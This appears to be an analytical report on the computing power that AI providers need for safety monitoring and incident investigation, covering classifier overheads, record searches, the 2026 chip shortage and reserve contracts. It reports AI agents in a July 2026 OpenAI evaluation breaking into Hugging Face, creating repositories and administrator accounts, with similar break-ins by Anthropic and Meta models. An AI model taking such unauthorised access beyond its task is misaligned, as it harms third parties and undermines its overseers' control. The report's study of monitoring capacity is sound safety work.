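| Production version | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The last figure is consistent with Anthropic's "roughly 1%". Most of the saving comes from checking in stages, and the rest from reusing work the main model has already done. In an earlier experiment, researchers at Anthropic found that using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised inference costs by about 25%. Their best alternative read the main model's internal computations and added only one layer's worth of compute. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often dozens, so one more layer's worth would add a little over 1% in a model with 80 layers.

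These overheads are shares of the computing power used for inference, not of a provider's whole fleet of chips. If serving customers takes 27% of the fleet, the upper estimate for Anthropic, then a 1% overhead uses about 0.3% of the fleet. Running the 2025 classifiers on all of Anthropic's customer traffic would have used more than 6% of the fleet, which is more than its safety research seems to use, so a manager looking for spare chips would have had good reason to look there.

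This covers only one kind of monitoring. OpenAI has not quantified the "significant compute cost" of monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions, and reading the full record of an agent that works for hours takes much more computing power than scanning a short answer.

The compute savings of a staged system also depend on the heavier stage running rarely. Suppose that stage would add 25% to inference compute if it read all traffic. If the first stage passes on 2% of traffic, the heavier stage adds only 0.5%. If a wave of attacks raises that share to 20%, the heavier stage adds 5%. The provider then has to find ten times as much compute for it, or raise the threshold for passing traffic on and let more of the attacks through.

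### Searching a month of records

Live monitoring reads each exchange once, on the day it happens, but after an incident investigators may have to read weeks of records quickly.

Suppose that reading one day's traffic takes 2% of a provider's fleet for a day. Reading 30 days of records then takes 30 × 2%, or 60% of the fleet for a day. Spread over a week, the same search takes about 8.6%. More generally:

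share of fleet needed = m × D × k ÷ T

where m is the share needed to read a day's traffic in a day, D is the number of days of records, k is the cost of the search method relative to reading everything in full, and T is the number of days the search may take.

The calculation assumes that traffic was steady over the month, that the provider kept the records, that it reads each one once, and that the work divides evenly across its chips. Including live monitoring, which has to continue during the search, the totals are 62% and 10.6%. If traffic grew during the month, there are fewer old records and the search needs a little less computing power.

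The 2% is an assumption, but published overheads offer a rough check. With 27% of the fleet serving customers, a filter that adds 25% to inference uses nearly 7% of the fleet, while the newest classifiers use about 0.3%. At 7%, a 30-day search would take the entire fleet two days.

The newest classifiers need little computing power, partly because they read numbers that the model computes while it answers. They may not be much help with old records, because the provider has to run the old text through a model again unless it stored those numbers, which would take an enormous amount of space.

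The next table starts from the 2% assumption and changes the search.

| Search | Share of fleet for one day | Share of fleet for a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 days, read in full | 60% | 8.6% |
| A random tenth of the records | 6% | 0.9% |
| A cheap first pass over everything, then a full reading of the top 2% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| All 30 days, with a model that costs five times as much to run | Impossible (300%) | 43% |
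| 72 days, read in full | Impossible (144%) | 21% |

Sampling can show how common something is, but it is likely to miss individual cases. If an attacker left traces in 20 conversations, a random tenth of the records has an 88% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 41% if there were only five. Even a successful sample usually finds only one or two of the conversations, so investigators then need to pull the rest of that account's history. If the attacker used only one account, this takes much less searching than going through all the records.

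A first pass that uses little computing power can check every record, so it is better suited to rare events. In the table, it takes a twentieth of the computing power of a full reading. But investigators never see what it misses, and in the first days of an incident they may not know what to tell it to look for. They can set it to flag more records. If it flags 20% of them instead of 2%, the one-day search takes 15% of the fleet, which is still a quarter of what a full reading would take.

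Even a full search completed in one day would use only about 0.16% of a provider's annual compute, which would cost about $30 million at Anthropic's average spending in the first half of 2026. The difficulty is getting enough chips on the day they are needed. Cutting off every customer would free only about 27% of the fleet, so a provider that wanted all the records read within a day would have to interrupt research too. The size of the reserve it should buy depends mostly on how long it can wait for the results.

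### What OpenAI's response involved

During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report describes the response in some detail.

OpenAI first had to stop the evaluation and the models involved. It received an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it connected the alert to the Hugging Face break-in and blocked the evaluation from running. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it halted all training and inference for the main model involved and for models derived from it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), some model work was still on hold in late August, and OpenAI had delayed the release of Astra.

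A pause like this can involve far more compute than the search. If a provider stops work on a fifth of its fleet for two weeks, it idles the equivalent of 2.8 days of the whole fleet's output, almost five times as much as the full 30-day search in the example. But it can use the idle chips for other work, including the search. An incident in a provider's own research may therefore free some of the compute needed to investigate it. Misuse by a customer frees almost none, because the provider bans that account and other customers keep using the service.

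Cleaning up also cost OpenAI some capacity when it needed more, because machines under repair can't do other work. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 software repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They began rebuilding a compromised cluster of machines, along with its databases and storage. OpenAI later used its own models to search critical infrastructure for weaknesses, which also takes inference compute.

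People did much of the work. OpenAI calls its effort a "whole-of-company response", with teams reporting regularly to senior executives. It brought in outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, reviewed how the models had behaved. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks that followed. Few outside specialists do this kind of work, and several companies may want them in the same month.

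The earliest related event OpenAI describes was on 8 May, 72 days before the alert of 19 July. A 30-day search would have gone back only to 19 June. OpenAI presumably searched the records of its research systems rather than all of its customer traffic, so the 72-day row in the table overstates the computing power it needed. Still, a provider that plans for a 30-day search, or keeps records for only 30 days, could miss the start of a similar incident.

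More computing power would probably not have led staff to raise the alarm sooner, because they already had the evidence. The failures were in judgement and communication. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents had internet access they should not have had, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not learn how significant this was. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated another alert and advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

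The agents were also running without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have classified the activity as unsafe, and that it left them off to measure the models' full abilities. The incident is therefore good evidence of what a response requires, but it doesn't indicate that a provider cut monitoring to save compute.

When Hugging Face staff tried to use AI models to investigate the break-in, the models' safety filters interfered, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). Filters designed to detect attacks can easily flag an investigator's questions as an attacker's. Surge capacity for incident response is therefore of little use without a model that will read and explain malicious code.

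### What the companies have not disclosed

OpenAI's account of its response gives no figures for staff hours, records searched, compute used in the investigation or compute idled by the pause. Hugging Face asked for the agents' records, and eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that researchers could use them to reconstruct events without relying entirely on OpenAI's version. Those records would still not show how many people and chips OpenAI needed to deal with the consequences.

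It is a little clearer how often such work is needed. In September, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released six at once. A provider should probably plan for several investigations a year, most of them much smaller than this one.

METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Details of how a company divides its compute could also help competitors, so companies may object to more openness about monitoring for the same reason.

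Neither company has published the share of its total computing power that goes to monitoring customers, or how that share changes when demand jumps. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work in chip-hours, and its sample log lists monitoring as a separate type of work. Dean and Larsen designed the log to verify a slowdown in AI development, and outsiders would still need a way to check the entries. But a provider that kept such a log could compare a quiet week with a busy one and see whether monitoring had kept up with traffic.

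## What companies have cut when money or computing power ran short

When AI companies ran short of chips in 2026, they limited use at busy hours, turned away new subscribers and closed a well-known product. The main news reports on the shortage mention no cut to monitoring. Technology companies have cut safety staff, safety research and testing time before, though often to save money or launch sooner rather than because they lacked chips.

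### The 2026 shortage

Software that connects directly to OpenAI's models went from using six billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by late March 2026, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic's equivalent service worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual standard of 99.99% allows 13 minutes. The head of the software company Retool moved its AI agent to an OpenAI model because of the outages, although he thought Anthropic's model was better.

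Chip rents rose too. A one-year contract for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Short rentals of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose faster, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in the two months to April, according to the price tracker Ornn. The earlier example of the last hour of monitoring uses these Ornn prices. Tunguz, using the same index, reported that the rent for the B200, a Blackwell model, more than doubled in six weeks, to $4.95 in late April.

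Chip rents kept climbing for most of the year. By late October, the B200 cost 120% more to rent than in January, and the older H200 cost 160% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive, although chips normally lose value as they age.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens that AI chips could produce with the number that people might want. The supply estimate covers two types of Blackwell chip, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all of them ran one large open model on requests typical of coding agents, they could produce about six billion output tokens a second. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it at the rates reported for Meta and Apple, they would use between 200 million and four billion tokens a second.

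Epoch AI estimates that supply grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold a year. Demand would overtake supply in four or five months starting from the high estimate, or in more than three years starting from the low one. The calculation counts only Blackwell chips and assumes that none of them are training models. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and the rents and outages are better evidence that a shortage had begun.

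The market for computing power began to ease in November 2026. The B200's hourly rent fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays reporting by The Information. An executive at a company that runs models for others said rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40% in a few weeks. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI start-ups are trying to get rid of servers they rented.

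Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX also cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters by 20 to 35%, and that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips. New US rules that restrict Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres may free more of those chips for American buyers.

It is too early to call this a glut. If B200 rents held steady between late October and 8 November, they were still about twice their January level after falling 8.8%. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects Anthropic to keep renting from the company and perhaps to want another 10 gigawatts. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that Musk also says rents are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for large, well-connected clusters. He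 has a commercial interest in that claim because he is selling such clusters.

If Musk is right, the easing should help monitoring more than training. Training a large model needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. Checking old conversations can be split into many small, independent jobs, so a provider could run it on the small clusters and older chips that are getting cheaper.

### What providers rationed

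The table lists the main limits that companies imposed, most of them taken from The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*.

| When | Company | What it limited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Google | Free access to its Gemini 3 model |
| March 2026 | Windsurf, a coding tool | Use per day and per week |
| Late March 2026 | Anthropic | Subscribers' use on weekday mornings, US Pacific time |
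| April 2026 | OpenAI | Daily use on its Plus subscription |
| 20 April 2026 | GitHub | New sign-ups for three Copilot plans |
| 26 April 2026 | OpenAI | Sora, its video app, which it shut down |

Most of these limits fell on people who paid nothing or a flat fee. GitHub said it paused sign-ups for Copilot, its coding assistant, to protect the service for existing customers. Long sessions in which several agents work in parallel had begun to use far more computing power than its plans allowed for. According to The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups*, a GitHub vice-president wrote that a handful of requests could now cost the company more than a customer's monthly fee. Turning away customers whose use costs more than they pay saves money as well as computing power.

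OpenAI closed Sora partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" about what not to pursue. After the closure, OpenAI also no longer had to check new Sora videos for harmful content, so if its monitoring fell after April, that would not necessarily mean weaker protection.

In May, after renting Colossus 1 gave it more chips, Anthropic said it would remove the peak-hour limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Tom's Hardware.

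The companies apparently ranked their work by what it earned, as the argument for expecting cuts assumes. Monitoring earns nothing directly, so it should have ranked near the bottom. The reports on the shortage by Hindustan Times, The Decoder and Tech Brew describe limits, outages and abandoned products, but none mentions a cut to a provider's own monitoring. This is weak evidence that no cut took place, because outsiders would probably not have noticed one.

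A better reason to doubt that providers cut their classifiers is that, by a rough calculation, doing so would have relieved a shortage only briefly. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by about 1.2% a day in early 2026. If its need for computing power grew as fast, switching off classifiers that add 1% to the computing power used for inference would have covered less than one day's growth. Switching off the 2025 version, which added 23.7%, would have covered about 17 days. Cutting classifiers could not have solved a shortage of this size, though a manager trying to end an outage that afternoon might still have been tempted.

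The calculation doesn't cover checks that take more time and resources, such as reading the full records of agents' work. A provider could have let those fall behind for weeks and caught up later.

### Google's limits on Meta

In the 2026 case closest to a cut in safety work, Google told a customer, Meta, in March that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy on its Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used Gemini to find harmful posts and scams because it did this better than Meta's own Llama models. Google had restricted other customers too, but Meta was affected most because it wanted so much capacity. The Financial Times first reported the restrictions on 28 June.

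The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently, according to Quartz. Meta was also moving moderation work from Google's Gemini to Muse Spark, its newer in-house model. Nusca (2026) notes in *Google* that the limits were still in place in late June. Both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times.

Google was itself short of chips. It had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told investors in April that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand.

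None of these articles reports that the shortage weakened Meta's moderation, or establishes that the limits affected moderation at all. For example, if Meta had wanted 100 units of Gemini capacity, including 20 for moderation, and received 70, it could have kept all 20 for moderation by cutting its other uses from 80 units to 50. The reported delays to internal projects would fit such a choice, but Meta has not described how it divided the capacity it received.

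The limits may not have caused Meta's move to Muse Spark. The Next Web says they sped up a change Meta was already making to rely less on other companies' models. Users lost protection if Muse Spark is worse than Gemini at finding scams and harmful posts, but the articles give no figures comparing the two.

Meta's published enforcement figures might help answer the question, but they would be hard to interpret because Meta loosened some of its moderation rules in January 2025 and cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026. A fall in the number of posts it removed could reflect either change.

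The case still shows a risk for companies that buy safety checks from a provider, which may treat those checks as ordinary customer traffic and limit them along with everything else. Meta could fall back on its own model, but a small social network or a bank that screens payments with a rented model probably couldn't. It would have to find another provider during the shortage or run fewer checks.

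### The capacity Amazon keeps back

Amazon's statements suggest that some capacity remains available to customers who haven't booked ahead. In July 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company could not meet all of that year's demand and expected the same in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Amazon had raised its planned capital spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion but attributed the increase to higher memory prices, so the extra money may not buy more capacity.

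On 23 October Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said the company's cloud capacity was largely sold out through 2027 and that customers had already taken a good part of 2028's. But he added, "We always leave a certain amount for on demand", according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*. Amazon keeps this capacity for EC2, which rents out servers, and Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models.

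This headroom is the closest an ordinary customer can get to surge capacity without a reservation. A team that suddenly had to search a month of records could try to rent machines from it. But Jassy did not say how large it is or promise it to anyone in particular. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that customers discussing his remarks said they had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 servers on demand, and described similar problems at other cloud companies. These anecdotes can't establish how often requests fail.

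On-demand capacity can also disappear because customers won't release it. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that companies with on-demand chips were keeping them despite higher prices, since they might not get them again. This was sensible for each company, but it made the shared pool work more like a set of private reservations, so someone who needed chips for only two days could find none.

Better evidence comes from an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained in 2025, as relayed in CNews' *Клиенты облаков Amazon бегут к клиентам из-за нехватки мощностей* (2025). Epic Games took a $10 million Fortnite project to Google because Amazon could not give it a high enough usage limit on Bedrock. Delays in raising limits for other customers, including the software company Atlassian and a Singapore government agency, postponed at least $52.6 million in sales.

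The payment company Stripe and two financial firms, Robinhood and Vanguard, dropped plans to move work to Amazon's Bedrock after Amazon took a long time to approve extra capacity and refused to handle irregular peaks in their use. A large search after an incident would cause the same kind of peak. Amazon was willing to lose sales rather than promise capacity for such peaks, so a safety team should not expect to get it just by asking.

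### Microsoft and Facebook in 2020

When the pandemic closed offices in March 2020 and demand for cloud computing surged, Microsoft published its priorities for new capacity. It gave top priority to emergency and health services, critical government systems, and the basic functions that people working from home needed in Teams, its meeting software.

Microsoft limited free offers and temporarily capped some resources for new subscribers. It also reduced video resolution in Teams and checked less often whether users were online or typing. Microsoft first reported a 775% increase in use of its cloud services where people were staying at home. It later corrected this, saying the figure was the increase in the number of people using Teams for calls and meetings in Italy over one month.

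A large supplier can rank customers by public importance and make a service slightly worse to keep it running. Free users and new customers lost out first, as they did in 2026. Microsoft's list covered only outside uses of its cloud, so it doesn't show whether the company protected its own security monitoring.

Facebook's experience in 2020 is closer to the problem of monitoring. In March it sent many of its human reviewers home, and some of their work was too sensitive to do there. Facebook acted on about 1.7 million pieces of content about suicide and self-injury on its main service in the first quarter and 911,000 in the second. It attributed the fall to having fewer reviewers.

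Over the same period, the company's hate speech removals rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million posts because it had expanded its automated detection. These figures don't measure how much harmful content remained, but they show how losing staff can weaken one kind of protection while automated systems expand another. The company lost staff because of a health emergency, not a lack of money or chips, but a company that dismisses reviewers to save money could see the same effect.

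### Layoffs in 2022 and 2023

The earlier reasoning about fixed bills implies that companies short of money will cut people before computing power. Many technology companies did cut safety staff in 2022 and 2023. The best-documented case is Twitter (now X), which Elon Musk bought in October 2022. He dismissed about half its employees the following week, saying that the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

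Twitter at first cut its trust and safety department, which dealt with abuse on the service, less than the rest of the company. Yoel Roth, who led the department, said it had lost about 15% of its staff. Twitter, later renamed X, then made deeper cuts. In January 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published figures it had required X to provide. They showed that X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% since the takeover, including 80% of the department's engineers. X also took 20% longer to respond to users' reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages.

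Protection was slower after Twitter's cuts, but this case doesn't show how much financial pressure contributed. Musk also believed that Twitter had restricted speech too much, and he might have reduced moderation even if the company had been profitable. Losing engineers can also weaken automated monitoring. The software can keep running after the people who built it leave, but spammers and scammers change their methods, and fewer people remain to update it.

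CNBC reported in May 2023 that Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also shrunk teams working on trust, safety or ethics while cutting costs. At Meta, the layoffs reportedly ended a fact-checking project that had taken half a year to build.

Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, according to the newsletter Platformer. The team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI, had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven the year before. Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and that it had added people to do this work elsewhere in the company. Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the time, so it could have afforded to keep seven people. Safety work can lose its budget because managers change their priorities,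 even when the company has plenty of money.

These layoffs support the prediction about staff, but they are weak evidence of what a provider would do with chips it had already paid for. Most of the teams worked on social networks or advised product designers, and no provider in these cases switched off automated checks on its models.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The strongest public evidence of safety researchers going short of computing power concerns OpenAI. In July 2023 it created a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

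OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because the share was based on the computing power the company had in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then and tripled its total every year. Setting aside 20 units would take 20% of the total at first, less than 7% after a year and about 2% after two years. If the 20 units were instead a total to be spread over the four years, the team would get five units' worth each year. OpenAI did not say which it meant.

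Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to 20% and OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

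OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety. A few months later he described the promise as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This covers far more than one team's research, and under a broad enough definition of safety it could include work that OpenAI already did for its products. Altman's statement included no method for checking whether the company met the commitment.

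Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people, but Leike made the central complaint under his own name and had been in a position to know. The evidence fits the prediction that safety research is easy to postpone when other teams want the same chips. Checking how customers used ChatGPT was a different kind of work, and the evidence does not show that OpenAI cut it.

OpenAI also faced complaints that it was rushing its safety tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that it had squeezed tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a launch date. A spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had been given less than a week to test another model before its planned release. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model.

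OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This could be true, since a shorter test need not be weaker if software can do in a day what used to take people a month. But some dangerous abilities take testers weeks to discover because they have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model, and automation may not replace that learning.

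The reports blamed competition and launch dates, not a shortage of chips. But tight deadlines can make a shortage worse. A set of tests that needs 1,000 chip-days takes 50 days on 20 chips. To finish in five days, the company needs 200 chips at once, probably in the same week that it is preparing to serve the new model to customers.

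## Contracts that reserve capacity for safety work

A provider can avoid a last-minute scramble for chips by reserving them in advance. AI companies already sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars to secure chips for training and serving customers, and they could also reserve chips for safety work without waiting for a new law.

There is a good case for leaving the job of reserving capacity to private contracts. A provider knows its own traffic and past incidents better than any regulator, so it can judge how much capacity a response would need. A supplier with many customers can keep machines on standby more cheaply than each customer could alone. A contract also lets managers decide in advance, when there is no emergency. In the earlier example, a binding contract at $2.75 would have kept the last hour of monitoring running when the price jumped to $4.08.

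An ordinary reservation secures chips for the provider without determining which of its teams use them. If the sales team can take the safety team's chips whenever customers are waiting, the provider has just bought more capacity for its customers. A useful contract has to both secure the chips and restrict their use.

### A dedicated reservation

In the simplest design, a provider rents a fixed number of chips that only its safety team can use. The provider pays the full rent all year, even when the chips are idle. Nobody has to declare an emergency, and the team can start work within minutes because the machines are already running.

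AWS rents cloud machines on similar payment terms. According to AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*, a customer that reserves 20 machines and runs 15 pays the normal hourly rate for all 20.

A reserve equal to 1% of Anthropic's fleet would cost roughly $180 million a year at the company's average spending in the first half of 2026. It could complete the two-stage search of 30 days of records, described earlier, in about four days, but reading every record in full would take 60 days. A dedicated reservation therefore suits steady work such as monitoring. Between incidents, the team can use spare chips to clear its backlog or run safety research. A provider that wants to read everything after a rare incident needs a way to get far more chips for a short time.

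### A capacity option

A capacity option gives a provider the right, for a fee, to call on computing capacity later at an agreed price. Until the safety team calls on that capacity, the supplier uses the chips for other work and the provider pays only the fee. When the team calls, the supplier clears that work and hands over the machines, and the provider pays the agreed price for as long as it keeps them.

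The provider and its supplier have to agree on what justifies calling the reserved chips. If the provider can call them at any time, it will do so whenever market rents rise above the agreed price and give the chips to customers. If it first has to prove that an incident is serious, it may lose the most important days of the investigation. A reasonable compromise is to let safety staff call the chips immediately and have an auditor check afterwards what they ran. Delivery can take minutes if the supplier has filled the machines with jobs it can interrupt, but much longer if it has to wait for another customer's contract to end.

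Aid agencies have similar arrangements for physical goods. They keep relief supplies in their own warehouses and also contract with manufacturers for standby access to production, according to *Expecting the Unexpected* from the Wisconsin School of Business.

Traders may soon offer a different kind of option on chips, tied to rental prices. The consultancy BCG argues that these options would have to pay out in cash because moving chip-hours between buyer and seller is impractical. Cash would help a safety team outbid other buyers in a shortage, but not if nobody had chips to rent, so the team needs an option that delivers machines.

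### Interruptible sales

One objection to any reserve is that idle chips are wasteful, especially while customers are waiting. BCG cites an estimate that some companies use as little as 5% of the capacity of the AI clusters they rent or own, and a safety reserve could add to that waste.

Other work can use the reserved chips until the safety team needs them. The owner lends or sells the spare capacity but keeps the right to take it back at once, which is known as pre-emption. Since November 2025, AWS has let customers do this with their reservations. AWS's *Amazon EC2 announces interruptible Capacity Reservations* (2025) lists training machine-learning models among the suitable uses for the borrowed machines.

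AWS's *Optimize unused capacity with Amazon EC2 interruptible capacity reservations* describes an example from a financial company. A trading team has reserved 100 machines but leaves about 60% of them idle at night and at weekends, so it lends 60 to the data analysis team. When markets become volatile, the traders ask for all 60 back. The analysts' software gets a two-minute warning, saves its work and shuts down, and the machines return to the traders' reservation. The process can take a few minutes.

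The borrower pays the normal rate for the machines it uses, and the owner pays for those nobody borrows. If the analysts use 30 of the 60 machines, the traders pay for the other 30.

An AI provider could give its safety team the traders' role and its researchers the analysts' role, so that the safety team could take back machines the researchers were using. AWS also lets software reclaim the machines automatically when an alarm goes off. In a shortage, the safety team wouldn't have to persuade a research manager to give up chips in the middle of an important project.

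If a research job saves its progress once an hour, an interruption wastes half an hour of work on average. Large training runs are poorly suited to borrowed capacity because losing a few machines can stall thousands of others. Small independent experiments and overnight jobs are better suited. The AWS arrangement also works only within one customer's organisation, so a provider that wanted to sell its spare capacity to outsiders would need a separate contract.

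### Mutual aid

In a mutual-aid agreement, several providers promise to lend one another chips after a serious incident. Nobody pays a standing fee. The provider in trouble declares an incident under agreed rules, the others pause work that can wait, and the borrower pays for the chips it uses.

Pooling reserves saves a lot of capacity if incidents rarely coincide. Suppose ten providers each have a 5% chance on any day of needing 1,000 extra chips, and their incidents are independent. With separate reserves, they need 10,000 chips in total. A shared reserve of 3,000 would fall short on about one day in 1,000.

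No mutual aid agreement for safety work between AI providers appears to be public. The closest comparison is a proposed market for protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. In *Prediction-Driven Contract Matching with Controlled Overbooking for Cloud-Edge DDoS Scrubbing Markets* (2026), local operators sell more protection in advance than their own machines could deliver at once, and spend part of the revenue reserving extra capacity from a larger cloud. Unlike these operators, who pay for their backup, AI providers in a mutual aid agreement would depend on rivals keeping a promise.

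Incidents at different AI companies may also be related, as the cluster of break-ins in 2026 suggests, and all the lenders could be short of chips at the same time.

Mutual aid would probably also be the slowest design. The borrower would have to move private conversations onto a rival's machines and might have to adapt its software to different chips. This might take hours if the companies had agreed on security and tested the software in advance, and weeks otherwise. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from xAI shows that rivals can share machines, but Anthropic paid xAI a lot for it. An unpaid standby pact costs the least when idle, but it gives each member a reason to rely on the others' spare capacity instead of keeping its own.

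### How large the reserve should be

A provider that buys a capacity option has to decide how many chips to cover before it knows how many it will need. Three prices determine the answer:

- r is the daily fee for keeping one chip available.
- e is the additional price of using that chip for a day.
- v is the cost of going without a chip for a day when the safety team needs it.

Let Q be the number of chips in the reserve and D the number the team turns out to need. The expected daily cost is:

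r × Q + e × (average number of reserved chips used) + v × (average number of chips short)

Now add one more chip to the reserve. The provider pays the extra fee r every day. On days when D is greater than Q, it also uses the chip, paying e but avoiding the loss v. The extra chip therefore saves v − e multiplied by the chance that need exceeds the reserve. The provider should keep adding chips until this saving falls to r, which happens when:

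chance that need exceeds the reserve = r ÷ (v − e)

Economists call this a newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order papers before knowing how many people will buy them.

Suppose r is 1, e is 2, and the team's daily need for chips follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, so small needs are common and large ones increasingly rare. The chance that need exceeds Q is then exp(−Q/100). The table shows the best reserve if the loss from going without a chip is 6, which counts only the provider's own loss, and if it is 102, which also counts the harm to other people.

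| | Provider's own loss (v = 6) | Including harm to others (v = 102) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable chance that need exceeds the reserve | 1/4 | 1/100 |
| Best reserve | 139 chips | 461 chips |
| Average number idle | 64 | 362 |
| Average shortfall | 25 | 1 |

When v is 102, the larger reserve is the better choice even though it is idle most of the time, because a missing chip costs a hundred times as much as an idle one, which costs 1 a day.

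The same rule shows why an option can protect more work than a dedicated reservation. If a dedicated reservation costs the provider 3 a day per chip, used or not, then r is 3 and e is 0. The provider's best reserve falls from 139 chips to 69 when v is 6, and from 461 to 353 when v is 102. The cheaper option is realistic only if the supplier can earn money from the chips until the provider needs them, which is another reason to combine an option with interruptible sales.

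### Why a provider left to itself buys too little

Moving from 139 chips to 461 would cost the provider about 226 more a day, after counting the reduction in its own losses from shortages. It would save other people about 2,304 a day. A provider that considers only its own finances would refuse, although everyone together would be about 2,078 a day better off.

Rare incidents make the problem worse. Suppose the team needs no extra chips on 19 days out of 20 and an average of 2,000 on the other day. Average demand is still 100 chips, but the chance of needing any is 5%. The provider will accept a 25% chance of running short, so it reserves nothing. If harm to others counts, the best reserve is about 3,219 chips. The provider would reserve its first chip only if being one chip short cost it more than 22.

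Renting out idle chips narrows the gap. If borrowers pay half the daily fee, the provider in the table increases its reserve from 139 chips to 195, and if they pay 80%, to 277. But because renting makes idle chips cheaper to hold, it also raises the best reserve for society, so the provider still buys too few.

A provider's other contracts can also narrow the gap. If a large customer or an insurer requires the provider to pay 20 for every chip the safety team lacks, the provider's loss per missing chip rises from 6 to 26, and its best reserve rises to about 318 chips. The strongest argument for private contracts is that such payments turn other people's losses into the provider's own. But they work only for people who have a contract with the provider, and many victims of an AI-assisted attack won't have one.

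Providers may also misjudge how much capacity they need, since few have been through a major incident. If the team needs 200 chips on an average day but the provider plans for 100, the reserve will be half the right size even if the provider values every loss correctly.

### What research on rare surges adds

Operations researchers, who study how organisations should allocate scarce resources, have worked on more realistic versions of this problem. In *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness*, Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026) model a company that launches an AI product without knowing how popular it will be. At each review, the company decides how much capacity to add and, separately, whether to keep paying for the ability to add capacity faster later. That payment might cover reserved access, engineers on standby and approvals obtained in advance.

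A company that adds no capacity may have given up its quick access to more, which Zhou and colleagues call "exit", or it may be paying to keep that access, which they call "standby". The company has the same number of machines either way, but it can respond to a jump in demand only if it is on standby. A company that adds capacity must also choose whether to keep quick access for later. A company's current spending on chips is therefore a poor guide to how well prepared it is for an incident.

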